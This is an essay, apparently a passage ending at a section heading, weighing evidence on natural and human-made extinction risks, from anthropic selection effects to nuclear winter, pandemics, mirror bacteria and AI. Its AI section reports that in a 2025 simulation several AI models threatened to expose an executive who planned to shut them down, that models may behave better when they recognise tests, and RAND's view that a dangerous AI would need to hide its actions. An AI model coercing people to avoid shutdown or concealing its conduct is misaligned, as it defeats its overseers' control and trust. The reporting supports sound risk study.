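Tegmark and Bostrom also used the result to assess some people's fear that particle accelerators might trigger a vacuum collapse. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying Earth, but Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here to observe it if they had. Using the formation date avoids that objection. It implies that natural collapses happen at most about once per billion years, so if accelerators add at most a thousandth to that risk, they pose a danger of at most one in a trillion a year.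 Kent argues that, on sufficiently cautious assumptions, the safety report behind the thousandth figure supports only a tenth, which would make the limit one in ten billion a year. He also denies that one in a trillion is reassuringly small when everyone alive, and everyone who might live later, is at stake.

None of this helps much in estimating the risk from eruptions or disease, because the bound applies only to events that would leave a planet permanently lifeless. Humans could die out while bacteria and beetles survive.

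### How long observers take to arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues examined whether the selection effect makes the bound on human extinction itself unreliable. They define an observer as a species that can collect and analyse data on its own survival, for instance by dating fossils. Early humans couldn't do this. If our species needed a long time to learn how, anyone who calculates the bound must belong to a species that has already lasted a long time.

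How much this matters depends on how observers come about, so they tried four models.

| How a species becomes an observer | Effect on the survival bound |
|---|---|
| One chance step, equally likely every year | Raises the yearly limit by less than a factor of two |
| One chance step that becomes likelier over time | Limited, unless early observers are almost impossible |
| Several chance steps in sequence | Limited, unless early observers are almost impossible |
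| A fixed length of time, never sooner | Can remove the bound entirely |

The small effect in the first model may seem odd. If extinction is common, one would expect the only species left to do the calculation to be those that were lucky for a very long time.

In fact they would mostly have been lucky for a short time. Suppose the risk of extinction, μ, is one in 1,000 a year, and the chance of taking the step to observerhood, θ, is one in a million a year. A typical species lasts 1,000 years and would need a million to become an observer, so only about one species in a thousand succeeds. To succeed at age *s*, a species has to avoid extinction for *s* years, which has probability e^(−μ*s*), and also not have taken the step before then, which has probability e^(−θ*s*). The chance of first succeeding at age *s* is therefore proportional to

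e^(−(μ+θ)*s*)

and the average age of the successful species is 1/(μ + θ), or about 1,000 years. The danger removes nearly all the slow ones. Fewer than one successful species in 20,000 would have taken longer than 10,000 years, and practically none would have taken 200,000.

Bostrom asks what people on a dangerous planet should expect to see. They should expect to find that their species is young. Ours isn't, which is evidence against a high risk even after allowing for the selection effect.

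The correction is largest when observers are so unlikely that a species would normally wait almost forever for them. In that limit, the first model replaces the survival chance e^(−μ*t*) with

(1 + μ*t*) e^(−μ*t*)

At a yearly risk of one in 14,000, μ*t* is about 14 for a history of 200,000 years, so the correction multiplies the chance of a history that long by about 15. This raises it from one in a million to 15 in a million, which is still far too small to take seriously. With the correction, the highest yearly risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance of such a history rises from one in 14,000 to one in 12,000. For a one-in-ten chance, it rises from one in 87,000 to one in 53,000, or from about 0.11% to 0.19% a century.

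The second and third models can bias the record more. With two steps instead of one, and the same rates as above, the typical survivor would have a history of about 2,000 years, and more steps would lengthen it further. For observers to expect a history of about 200,000 years despite a yearly risk of one in 14,000, the multi-step model needs 16 steps in a row, and the rising-rate model needs an extremely steep rise. In either case, the chance of observers arising within the first 10,000 years would be less than one in a trillion.

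The fixed-time model is the extreme case. If a species needs exactly 195,000 years to become an observer, and ours has lasted 200,000, only the last 5,000 years count as evidence. The one-in-ten bound on extinction risk then rises to one in 2,200 a year, or 4.5% a century. If the required time is the full 200,000 years, the survival record sets no bound.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because it allows humans to have survived through extreme luck, but not to have reached science early through luck. Anyone who thinks humans survived a risk of one in 10,000 a year, at odds of one in 500 million, must also make the remarkable claim that reaching science early was even less likely. Otherwise, we should expect to be observers who reached science early, rather than late ones who survived by luck.

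They also cite archaeological evidence. Modern human behaviour, such as symbolic art and finely made blades, became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This important step happened more than 100,000 years earlier in some places than in others, so its timing doesn't look fixed. People learned to date fossils only in the last few centuries, however, so the finds show that one stage could come early but not that the whole sequence could.

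### Thomas's case that there is no bias

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no bias for these corrections to remove, because what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, and it doesn't matter in itself that you couldn't have had different evidence.

Thomas thinks our existence is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, even though we couldn't have observed one. The shadow seems to resemble a familiar mistake in sampling. Suppose Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can't learn from her catch how many small fish are in the pond, because the net couldn't have caught any. A past without fatal disasters seems equally uninformative. But if Sarah knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish.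 Thomas thinks our existence is evidence of the same kind, because it is much more probable if fatal disasters are rare.

He applies this to a version of the eruption model with many periods. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. The existence of people today supports a low P, since frequent eruptions would probably have killed everyone. But given that people exist, we should estimate P to be higher than the frequency of past eruptions, because survivors tend to come from histories with unusually few eruptions. The two effects cancel exactly, so the best estimate of P is the frequency in the record.

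Suppose there has been one eruption in 11 periods, and each eruption leaves survivors with probability 0.1. The true chance of an eruption per period is either one in 11, which matches the record, or one in two, which is 5.5 times higher.

| Probability of | If the chance is 1 in 11 | If the chance is 1 in 2 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life surviving all 11 periods | 39% | 0.14% | The lower, by 280 to 1 |
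| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 10% | 39% | The higher, by 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

The second row is the anthropic shadow. On its own, it would suggest that eruptions are much more common than the record indicates, but the first row is far stronger evidence. The factor of 5.5 correctly describes what survivors would see if P were known to be one half, but it doesn't follow that people who see one eruption in 11 periods should believe P is one half. Thomas compares that inference to ignoring how rare a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

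The cancellation is visible in the general formula that Ćirković and colleagues themselves give for a series of disasters. For *k* disasters in *N* periods, with α the chance of a disaster and β the chance that it is fatal, the probability of seeing that record and being alive is

(number of possible orders) × α^*k* × (1 − α)^(*N*−*k*) × (1 − β)^*k*

Only the last factor depends on survival, and it doesn't contain α. For any given β, the value of α that best fits the record is *k*/*N*, the same as for an ordinary series of coin tosses.

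If the argument has a weak point, it is the first row of the table, which treats our existence as evidence even though we could never have observed our non-existence. Thomas answers with a thought experiment in which Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies Earth's history from there. She could have found Earth lifeless, so for her its survival is plainly evidence that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack lives on Earth and knows the same facts about both planets. The only relevant difference is that he knows "I am Jack" while she knows "I am Jill", and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

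The same reasoning removes the corrections to the human survival bound. In Thomas's view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues leave out most of the evidence by taking it as given that humans lasted long enough to become observers. When he includes that evidence, the bound returns to its original value under all four models, including the fixed-time one. He also gets a tighter limit on vacuum collapse than Tegmark and Bostrom did. No collapse has reached us in 13.7 billion years, which alone puts τ above about 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

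### What a defender of the shadow has to accept

Crisford had reached much the same conclusion two years earlier in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), where he gives this example. You choose at random between two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You point your gun at yourself, pull the trigger and survive, and then have to play again with either gun. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while people who switch survive about once in a thousand. So it is better to keep your gun, which would be hard to explain if surviving the first round were no evidence of which gun you had.

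Jonas Moss defended the shadow in the comments on the post, arguing that an observer who could exist only in histories without a fatal event should calculate using those histories alone. This treats survival as certain, which brings the shadow back. Moss later withdrew the argument.

Crisford did find one way to defend the anthropic shadow, but it requires two conditions. There would have to be so many inhabited planets that some observers were bound to survive whatever the risk. We would also have to think of ourselves as a random sample from only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. Everyone in that group would be guaranteed to have survived to the present, so our survival would not be evidence about the risk. The first condition may well be true, but the second seems arbitrary, and it isn't clear what "the same point" would mean for aliens.

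Bostrom thought nobody could yet solve this problem, and it still has no agreed solution. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose one in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They count both the chance that someone with our evidence exists and the chance of being that person, and argue that the choice of group doesn't affect the conclusions that matter as long as the group is large enough. A group confined to one moment in each planet's history would probably be too small. But they offer only intuitive arguments for their claim and leave the formal theory for later.

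Thomas admits that his answer depends on a disputed choice about when to match one's beliefs to known chances. He would do so in ordinary situations, where people know who they are, without worrying about what someone who didn't know their own identity should think. That seems sensible, because the opposite choice would make ordinary statistics depend on how many people will ever live, even for a coin toss.

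*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) supports the same reading of survival with a simple model. Each planet gets a die roll that represents how well it sustains life, and in every round the planets with the lowest remaining number drop out. With ten-sided dice, the average roll among the remaining planets rises from 5.5 at the start to 9.5 by the ninth round, so the survivors are the planets with safe properties. The model leaves out luck, so it can't show how much luck matters on real planets, but it shows that selection can leave us on a planet that is safe as well as on one that has been lucky.

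### Evidence from outside our own history

For many hazards the dispute hardly matters, because there is evidence that doesn't depend on our ancestors' survival. Ćirković and colleagues note that astronomers can count the asteroids that pass near Earth, watch supernovae and gamma-ray bursts in other galaxies, and use what they know of our part of the Milky Way to estimate the risk from passing stars and black holes.

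Lunar craters offer a limited check on whether our survival biases Earth's impact record. They last far longer than craters on Earth, and a large impact on the Moon would not have stopped humans from evolving. But scientists can't yet date large numbers of them precisely, and most of the big ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. The telescope surveys are better evidence of the present danger from impacts.

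The selection effect is harder to rule out for volcanoes, because the record of eruptions comes from Earth. Fossils of other mammals help here. Whether an extinct antelope species lasted one million years or three made little difference to whether humans would exist, so the low extinction rates of mammals are much less exposed to the selection effect than our own history is. These rates also include extinctions from every cause, including disease and hazards that nobody has identified.

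The fossil record of other species can even show disasters that would have killed us. We can observe the Chicxulub impact, which coincided with the end of the dinosaurs, because our small ancestors survived it. Only disasters that would have ended our whole line of descent are missing, so the fossil record can reveal much of what threatens a large animal.

The survival record is less informative about threats to all life. *Estimating survival probability using the terrestrial extinction history* (2020) uses extinctions among marine animals to estimate that life on Earth had about a 15% chance of surviving to the present. That would make us somewhat lucky, but far less lucky than Bostrom's worry requires. But the estimate comes from Earth's own record, so someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would reject it. It also omits the bombardment four billion years ago and assumes that the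 extinction rates of recent marine animals apply to all earlier life.

Bostrom's question now has a fairly firm answer for the risk that natural hazards will end humanity in the next few centuries. The low estimate of that risk no longer depends on the general theory of how to reason from one's own existence, which remains unsettled. The survival bound needs no correction if Thomas is right, and otherwise changes by less than a factor of two in the simplest model. It fails only if he is wrong and observers almost never arise early. Even then, the extinction rates of other mammals would suggest a natural risk of around one in a million a year.

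## What near misses, simulations and experiments show about human-made hazards

If natural hazards carry a risk of about one in a million a year, human-made hazards must exceed that figure to be the greater risk. The fossil record has no evidence about hazards such as nuclear weapons, so researchers use smaller pieces of evidence, such as false alarms, climate simulations, laboratory accidents and safety calculations.

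These bear on different stages of a catastrophe. A false alarm at a missile base is evidence that a nuclear war could start, but it has no bearing on whether anyone would survive one. A simulation of famine after a war tells us nothing about how likely the war is. For each hazard,

risk of extinction = chance that the catastrophe starts × chance that it then kills everyone

and strong evidence for one factor can't make up for ignorance of the other.

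### Two occasions when nuclear war nearly started

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the US Navy blockaded the island. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Crew members later recalled that the captain, who had no contact with Moscow, wanted to fire the torpedo, and that a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Their accounts differ on how far the argument went.

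In the second case, just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system wrongly reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had registered as the glare of rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles.

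Nobody involved in either case wanted a nuclear war, so one could plausibly start by mistake. It is harder to know how close either case came to war. If Petrov had reported the warning as genuine, his superiors would still have had to believe it and decide to retaliate, and ground radar would have shown no missiles.

Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. He knew a great deal about the crisis, though not about the torpedo. If the world had since gone through ten crises that dangerous, each with a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war every time would have been (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%. There has been no nuclear war, so either such crises have been few or the true odds were lower than Kennedy's estimate.

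### From burning cities to famine

Nuclear explosions can't reach everyone directly, so the argument that nuclear war could cause extinction depends mostly on its effects on the climate. *Public health and nuclear winter* describes the mechanism. Explosions over cities and industrial areas start huge fires, which may send smoke into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above the clouds. No rain washes the smoke out there, so it stays up for years and spreads around the world. It blocks sunlight, which cools the ground and makes crops fail.

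The table gives results from simulations that feed the output of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries. The first five wars are between India and Pakistan. The last is mainly between the United States and Russia, with attacks on several other countries.

| Soot in the stratosphere (million tonnes) | Weapons on urban targets | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
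| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The wars with 250 weapons differ from one another in the size of their bombs. The last column shows the results if countries stop trading food, people eat half the grain that now feeds livestock, and everyone who gets any food gets just enough to live on. In the largest war, farmland cools by as much as 15°C, and crops provide about 90% fewer calories three or four years after the war.

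These simulations start with the soot already in the stratosphere, and getting it there is the most disputed step. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress requested, reviews the whole sequence but runs no new simulations. Its committee found the most uncertainty in the fires and their smoke, and in how farming and societies would respond. Nobody has good data on how much flammable material a modern city contains, or on how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. Smoke that stays below the stratosphere comes down within days or weeks, and models can't yet reliably predict how high the smoke from an intense urban fire would rise.

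The committee also questioned the size of the wars assumed in earlier research. Many studies included tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its entire arsenal, when about half is more likely. The largest war the committee proposed for future simulations uses 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in the bottom row of the table.

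Wildfires provide some real evidence on how high smoke can rise. After the large fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, sunlight warmed the smoke and lifted it high into the stratosphere, where it lasted for months. The simulations rely on the same process, but those fires sent up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war in the table involves 250 times as much.

Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, finds that scientists mostly divide according to where they work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to expect much less. Both groups largely agree that a lot of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the whole planet, but the weapons researchers think less soot would get that high. Ross suspects the weapons laboratories of protecting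 their interests, since nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal even if the enemy never fired back. That suspicion is a good reason to want independent checks of their work, but it isn't evidence of how high the soot would rise.

Better measurements would help research on nuclear winter, and some would not be hard to make. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no US federal agency has set up a research programme, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), an announcement from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation. A United Nations scientific panel was still preparing a new assessment in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a publication from an organisation of scientists who work on disarmament. Ross expects the assessment in 2027.

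### Why some people would probably survive

Even the worst war in the table leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the simulation. Some of those people would die of other causes, but a famine that kills four people in five falls far short of extinction.

The survivors would not be spread evenly. Australia does much better than most countries in the simulations because it grows a lot of wheat and its harvest holds up or even improves. New Zealand also suffers less than most. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines which crops could feed New Zealand if its foreign trade ended completely, without counting the food it normally stockpiles for export.

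The famine figures also leave out much of what people might do to survive, such as moving farms to warmer regions, building greenhouses or eating seaweed. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets made from such foods for the 150-million-tonne case, but notes that nobody knows how much industry, energy and trade would still function.

The famine simulations share this important gap, because they assume that farmers still have fuel, fertiliser and machinery. In its white paper *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could bring down water and power systems and economies far from the explosions. The simulations also leave out radioactive contamination and damage to the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of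 Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) finds a significant increase in the risk of sunburn in the worst years and estimates the extra deaths from skin cancer. These harms would be serious, but they could not plausibly kill everyone.

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that helped develop Cold War nuclear strategy, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team considered what would happen if someone fired all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads at the targets where they would do the most damage. Even then, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and the warheads would be too few to irradiate all the world's farmland. The team concluded that some people would most likely survive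 and could rebuild the population.

Toon is more pessimistic and thinks deaths from environmental change and social breakdown could approach the population of the planet. A death toll that high could still leave a few million survivors, which would prevent extinction. No climate or crop model covers whether those survivors could ever rebuild an advanced civilisation. If they never did, the war would still be an existential catastrophe.

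### Kennedy's odds in an average year

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that the risk of extinction from nuclear war in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound on natural risk, assuming that 0.1% of nuclear wars cause extinction. Using an average year instead of 1962 changes the comparison a great deal.

A crude estimate of the yearly chance of nuclear war can be made by assuming that 1962 was the only dangerous year since 1945. Spreading that year's one-in-three chance of war over 81 years gives about 0.4% a year. This is probably too low, since 1983 was also dangerous. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a study of maple leaves as emergency food, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year. The years since 1945 are too few to confirm that rate or rule it out.

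| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Extinction risk if 1 war in 100 kills everyone | If 1 in 1,000 does | If 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Kennedy, for 1962) | 1 in 300 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1% (two models) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.4% (1962 spread over 81 years) | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 243,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |

With the original 0.1% figure and an average year, the risk is at most one in 100,000. That is about a seventh of the loosest bound on natural risk, one in 14,000, and slightly below the bound of one in 87,000. The fourfold excess came entirely from the choice of year.

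But those bounds are upper limits. A nuclear risk of one in 100,000 is ten times the best guess for natural risk, which is one in a million. If only one nuclear war in 10,000 would kill everyone, the two risks are about equal.

Whether nuclear war is a greater extinction threat than all natural hazards together depends on the probability that such a war would kill everyone, which nobody has measured. The famine simulations suggest that this probability is small, because some people survive even in the worst case, but they can't show whether it is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000.

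### Engineered pathogens

Governments have built biological weapons, sometimes in secret. The Soviet Union ran a large programme after joining the treaty that bans them. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Small groups have also tried to make biological weapons. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make an anthrax weapon, then killed people with nerve gas.

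These cases are evidence that accidents happen and that a few people are willing to kill on a large scale. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so neither the leak nor the cult's plan could have started a pandemic. Nobody knows yet whether biotechnology will let someone make a disease much worse than any in nature. The equipment and skills needed have become cheaper and more common, and a designer could aim for combinations of traits that natural selection doesn't favor.

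Killing everyone is much harder than causing a terrible pandemic. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A disease would have to spare fewer than one person in a million to leave only a few thousand alive.

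To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach everyone. If one person in a thousand stayed isolated, eight million people would never be exposed, however deadly the disease was. Even so, the RAND team judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat, because someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with close to 100% lethality and release it so that it spread quickly around the world. They saw isolated communities as the main obstacle, and an attacker would have to hunt these down separately.

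No engineered pandemic has ever happened, so, unlike with nuclear war, there is no record of near misses to count. But because pathogens reproduce, a small release could in principle do more harm than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

### Mirror-image bacteria

In December 2024 a group of leading biologists warned about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules in living things can take two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same forms, with left-handed amino acids in its proteins and right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

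Immune systems and the viruses that infect bacteria both recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape both. The biologists thought it likely that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and could spread through the environment with little to stop them. They called for a halt to any attempt to create one, though some of them had been working towards that goal.

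Most of the evidence on mirror bacteria is indirect. Chemists have made individual mirror molecules, and ordinary enzymes have trouble breaking them down. How a whole mirror bacterium would behave has to be inferred. It might struggle to find food, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for it, although others have no handedness. Making a mirror bacterium would settle the question, but it would also create the hazard.

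Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss which research to stop. They disagreed more about the work that might lead to mirror bacteria than about the bacteria themselves. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and too broad a ban would block those drugs.

Mirror bacteria are a good test of how to count human-made risk because the risk they pose, unlike an asteroid's path, depends almost entirely on what people decide. If everyone refrains from building the organism, the risk is zero, and nobody will ever learn whether the fear was justified. Any estimate of the risk therefore has to include a forecast of how scientists and governments will behave.

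### Artificial intelligence

In the RAND study, which was mainly about AI, Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, not whether it would try.

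The team rejected nuclear weapons as a means but not the other two. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would make the whole planet uninhabitable. People already produce more plastic than that every year.

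In every scenario, the AI would have to do four things: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing for long enough, and then keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks that doing all four would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident, but that someone might build an AI capable of it, perhaps without meaning to.

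In a company simulated by the AI developer Anthropic in 2025, AI models from several developers read emails showing that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose him. This is evidence that a model can deceive or coerce people to pursue a goal that nobody intended to give it, which bears on RAND's third requirement. It isn't evidence that any model has the goal of causing extinction, could take over a chemical industry, or could survive without power stations and the people who run them.

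The test was also artificial, with the damaging information placed where the models would find it, so it can't show how often they would do this in ordinary use. Good behaviour in such tests is equally hard to interpret, because a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

AI could also make other hazards worse by helping people who want to cause harm. Mount (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks*, reports on a June 2025 meeting of specialists in AI, biology and policy held by the Federation of American Scientists. The participants concentrated on deliberate misuse and identified gaps in how researchers detect and understand such threats. An AI misused in this way needs no goals of its own, and most of RAND's four requirements no longer apply, because a person supplies the intent and carries out the physical actions.

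The most obvious weakness of the RAND study is that it covers only methods its three researchers could think of, and an AI much more capable than people might find others. This objection is fair, but an appeal to unknown methods can't be tested, and it would apply equally to any sufficiently clever opponent. It seems best to read the study as evidence that at least two routes to extinction are physically possible, though it gives no probability for either. It also excludes outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future, which also count as existential catastrophes.

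### Extreme climate change

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention a rough estimate from 2009 of a 1% chance that human activity will eventually warm the planet by 20°C, enough to make most of it too hot for people. Later research makes that estimate harder to believe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now estimates doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably cause 2.5°C to 4°C of warming. Even at 4°C per doubling, warming of 20°C would take five doublings, or 32 times the pre-industrial amount.

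That arithmetic assumes that each doubling has the same effect, which may not be true at very high levels. In one model, a type of low cloud that shades the oceans breaks up at about 1,300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, more than four times the pre-industrial level, and this adds another 8°C of warming. The modellers stress that this result is very uncertain. Most researchers who have looked for a direct path from climate change to extinction have not found a convincing one, though warming could make wars and famines more likely and recovery from them harder.

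### A catastrophe that proved impossible

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the first atomic bomb, raised the possibility that it would set the atmosphere on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen. If the explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy, which could heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction across the planet.

His colleague Hans Bethe soon worked out that this was very unlikely. Teller and two others set out the full argument in a report completed in 1946, a year after the first test. For the fire to spread, fusion has to produce energy faster than the hot gas loses it. At high temperatures, the electrons in the gas give off a lot of radiation, and they found that these losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, so the reaction would always die out. They still recommended further work, because the argument was complex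 and had little experimental support.

Countries have since carried out about 2,000 nuclear tests, and the physics is now well understood. The danger was never real, but it would have ranked near the top of a 1945 list of existential risks ordered by how alarming they sounded.

But the same community of physicists made a serious mistake about fusion. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equal to between 4 and 8 million tonnes of TNT, and got 15 million. They understood the nuclear physics, but had left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the ingredients of the fuel, which supplied most of the energy. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a good theory with a bad model. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat,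 and one of the boat's crew died.

Before the tests, highly capable people who knew that lives depended on the answer backed both the calculation about the atmosphere, which was right, and the one about lithium, which was wrong.

### When the chance of a mistake is larger than the risk

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. To get the overall chance, one also has to allow for the argument being wrong:

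P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw contributes a one in a million risk of disaster. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

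Mistakes are common enough to matter when judging a safety argument. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Many of these errors were harmless, so the figures are only a loose guide to how often a safety argument fails.

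Particle colliders are their main example. These machines smash particles together at close to the speed of light, and some people feared that a collision might produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State in 2000, one analysis put the chance of this below two in a billion for each year of operation. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is

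1 − 0.9999³⁰ ≈ 0.3%

which is more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported. But an error in the argument isn't a disaster, and the total depends on how likely the collider is to destroy the Earth if the argument fails.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Risk from a flawed argument | Total yearly risk, including the reported 2 in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 in a million | about 3 in a million |
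| 1 in a million | 3 in a billion | about 5 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 in a trillion | about 2 in a billion |

The possibility of error multiplies the risk by 1,500 in the top row and makes almost no difference in the bottom one. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea which row is right, and they argue that this ignorance is the problem. When they wrote, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva was about to start, and the world had 6.5 billion people. If the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster given that it was wrong had to be under 0.15% to keep the expected number of deaths below 1,000. They thought anyone who claimed a figure that low should justify it to the public.

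Most flawed proofs have true conclusions, and a mistake in a safety report doesn't make the collider dangerous. For strange matter to destroy the Earth, it would have to be more stable than ordinary matter, the collider would have to produce it, and it would have to carry the right electric charge. A mistake in the report would not make all three true. This suggests a figure well below 0.15%, though it is hard to say how far below.

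*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of an error in the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment at something like one in ten or one in 100, and treats this as most of the "ceiling" on the risk. This is correct for a ceiling, but it would be far too high as an estimate of the danger, because it assumes that any error in the assessment means the world will end.

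Ord and colleagues also describe one error that they say occurred. The New York collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that its safety case did not account for the selection effect. If Thomas is right about such effects, this omission was not an error. Either way, no danger turned out to have been missed because of it.

The best remedy is to have several independent arguments. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth, physicists gave three arguments. Any such black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it should keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have made any dangerous ones on Earth. If it neither evaporated nor kept its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to swallow the planet, or similar black holes would already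 have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. A shared mistaken assumption would make that much more likely.

It also matters who checks the argument. The American judge Richard Posner complained that the physicists who assessed the New York collider had strong reasons to want it built. According to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), he wanted a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival.

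Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning need not forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but with no plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance that the risk is one in a million raises the overall estimate to about one in ten million.

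The possibility of a mistake in the calculation is a reason to raise only extremely small estimates of human-made risk. It should usually lower high estimates, such as a 90% chance that a technology will kill everyone.

The low risk estimates for natural hazards such as impacts, eruptions and exploding stars also come from models that could be wrong, but the fossil record of other mammals provides an independent check. Cosmic rays that strike the Moon and the stars provide a similar check on estimates for colliders. Mirror bacteria and advanced AI have no known counterpart in nature, so a mistake in estimating the risk from either could go unnoticed until someone built one.

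## What expert estimates add

The record since 1945 is too short to show how dangerous human-made hazards are, so researchers also ask people to judge the probabilities directly. The best-known estimates come from Ord, who in *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and the chance of one from natural hazards at about one in 10,000. On those figures, human-made hazards are about 1,700 times as dangerous as natural ones.

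Bostrom's 2002 estimate of at least 25% can't be compared in this way, because he gave no time period and didn't divide it between natural and human-made dangers.

Most of Ord's total comes from technologies that are new or still to come. He gave one in ten to "unaligned" AI, meaning advanced AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and one in 30 to engineered pandemics. He gave nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each, and human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen another one in 30. These numbers are his own judgement, and he hopes only that they have the right order of magnitude.

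### The 2022 forecasting tournament

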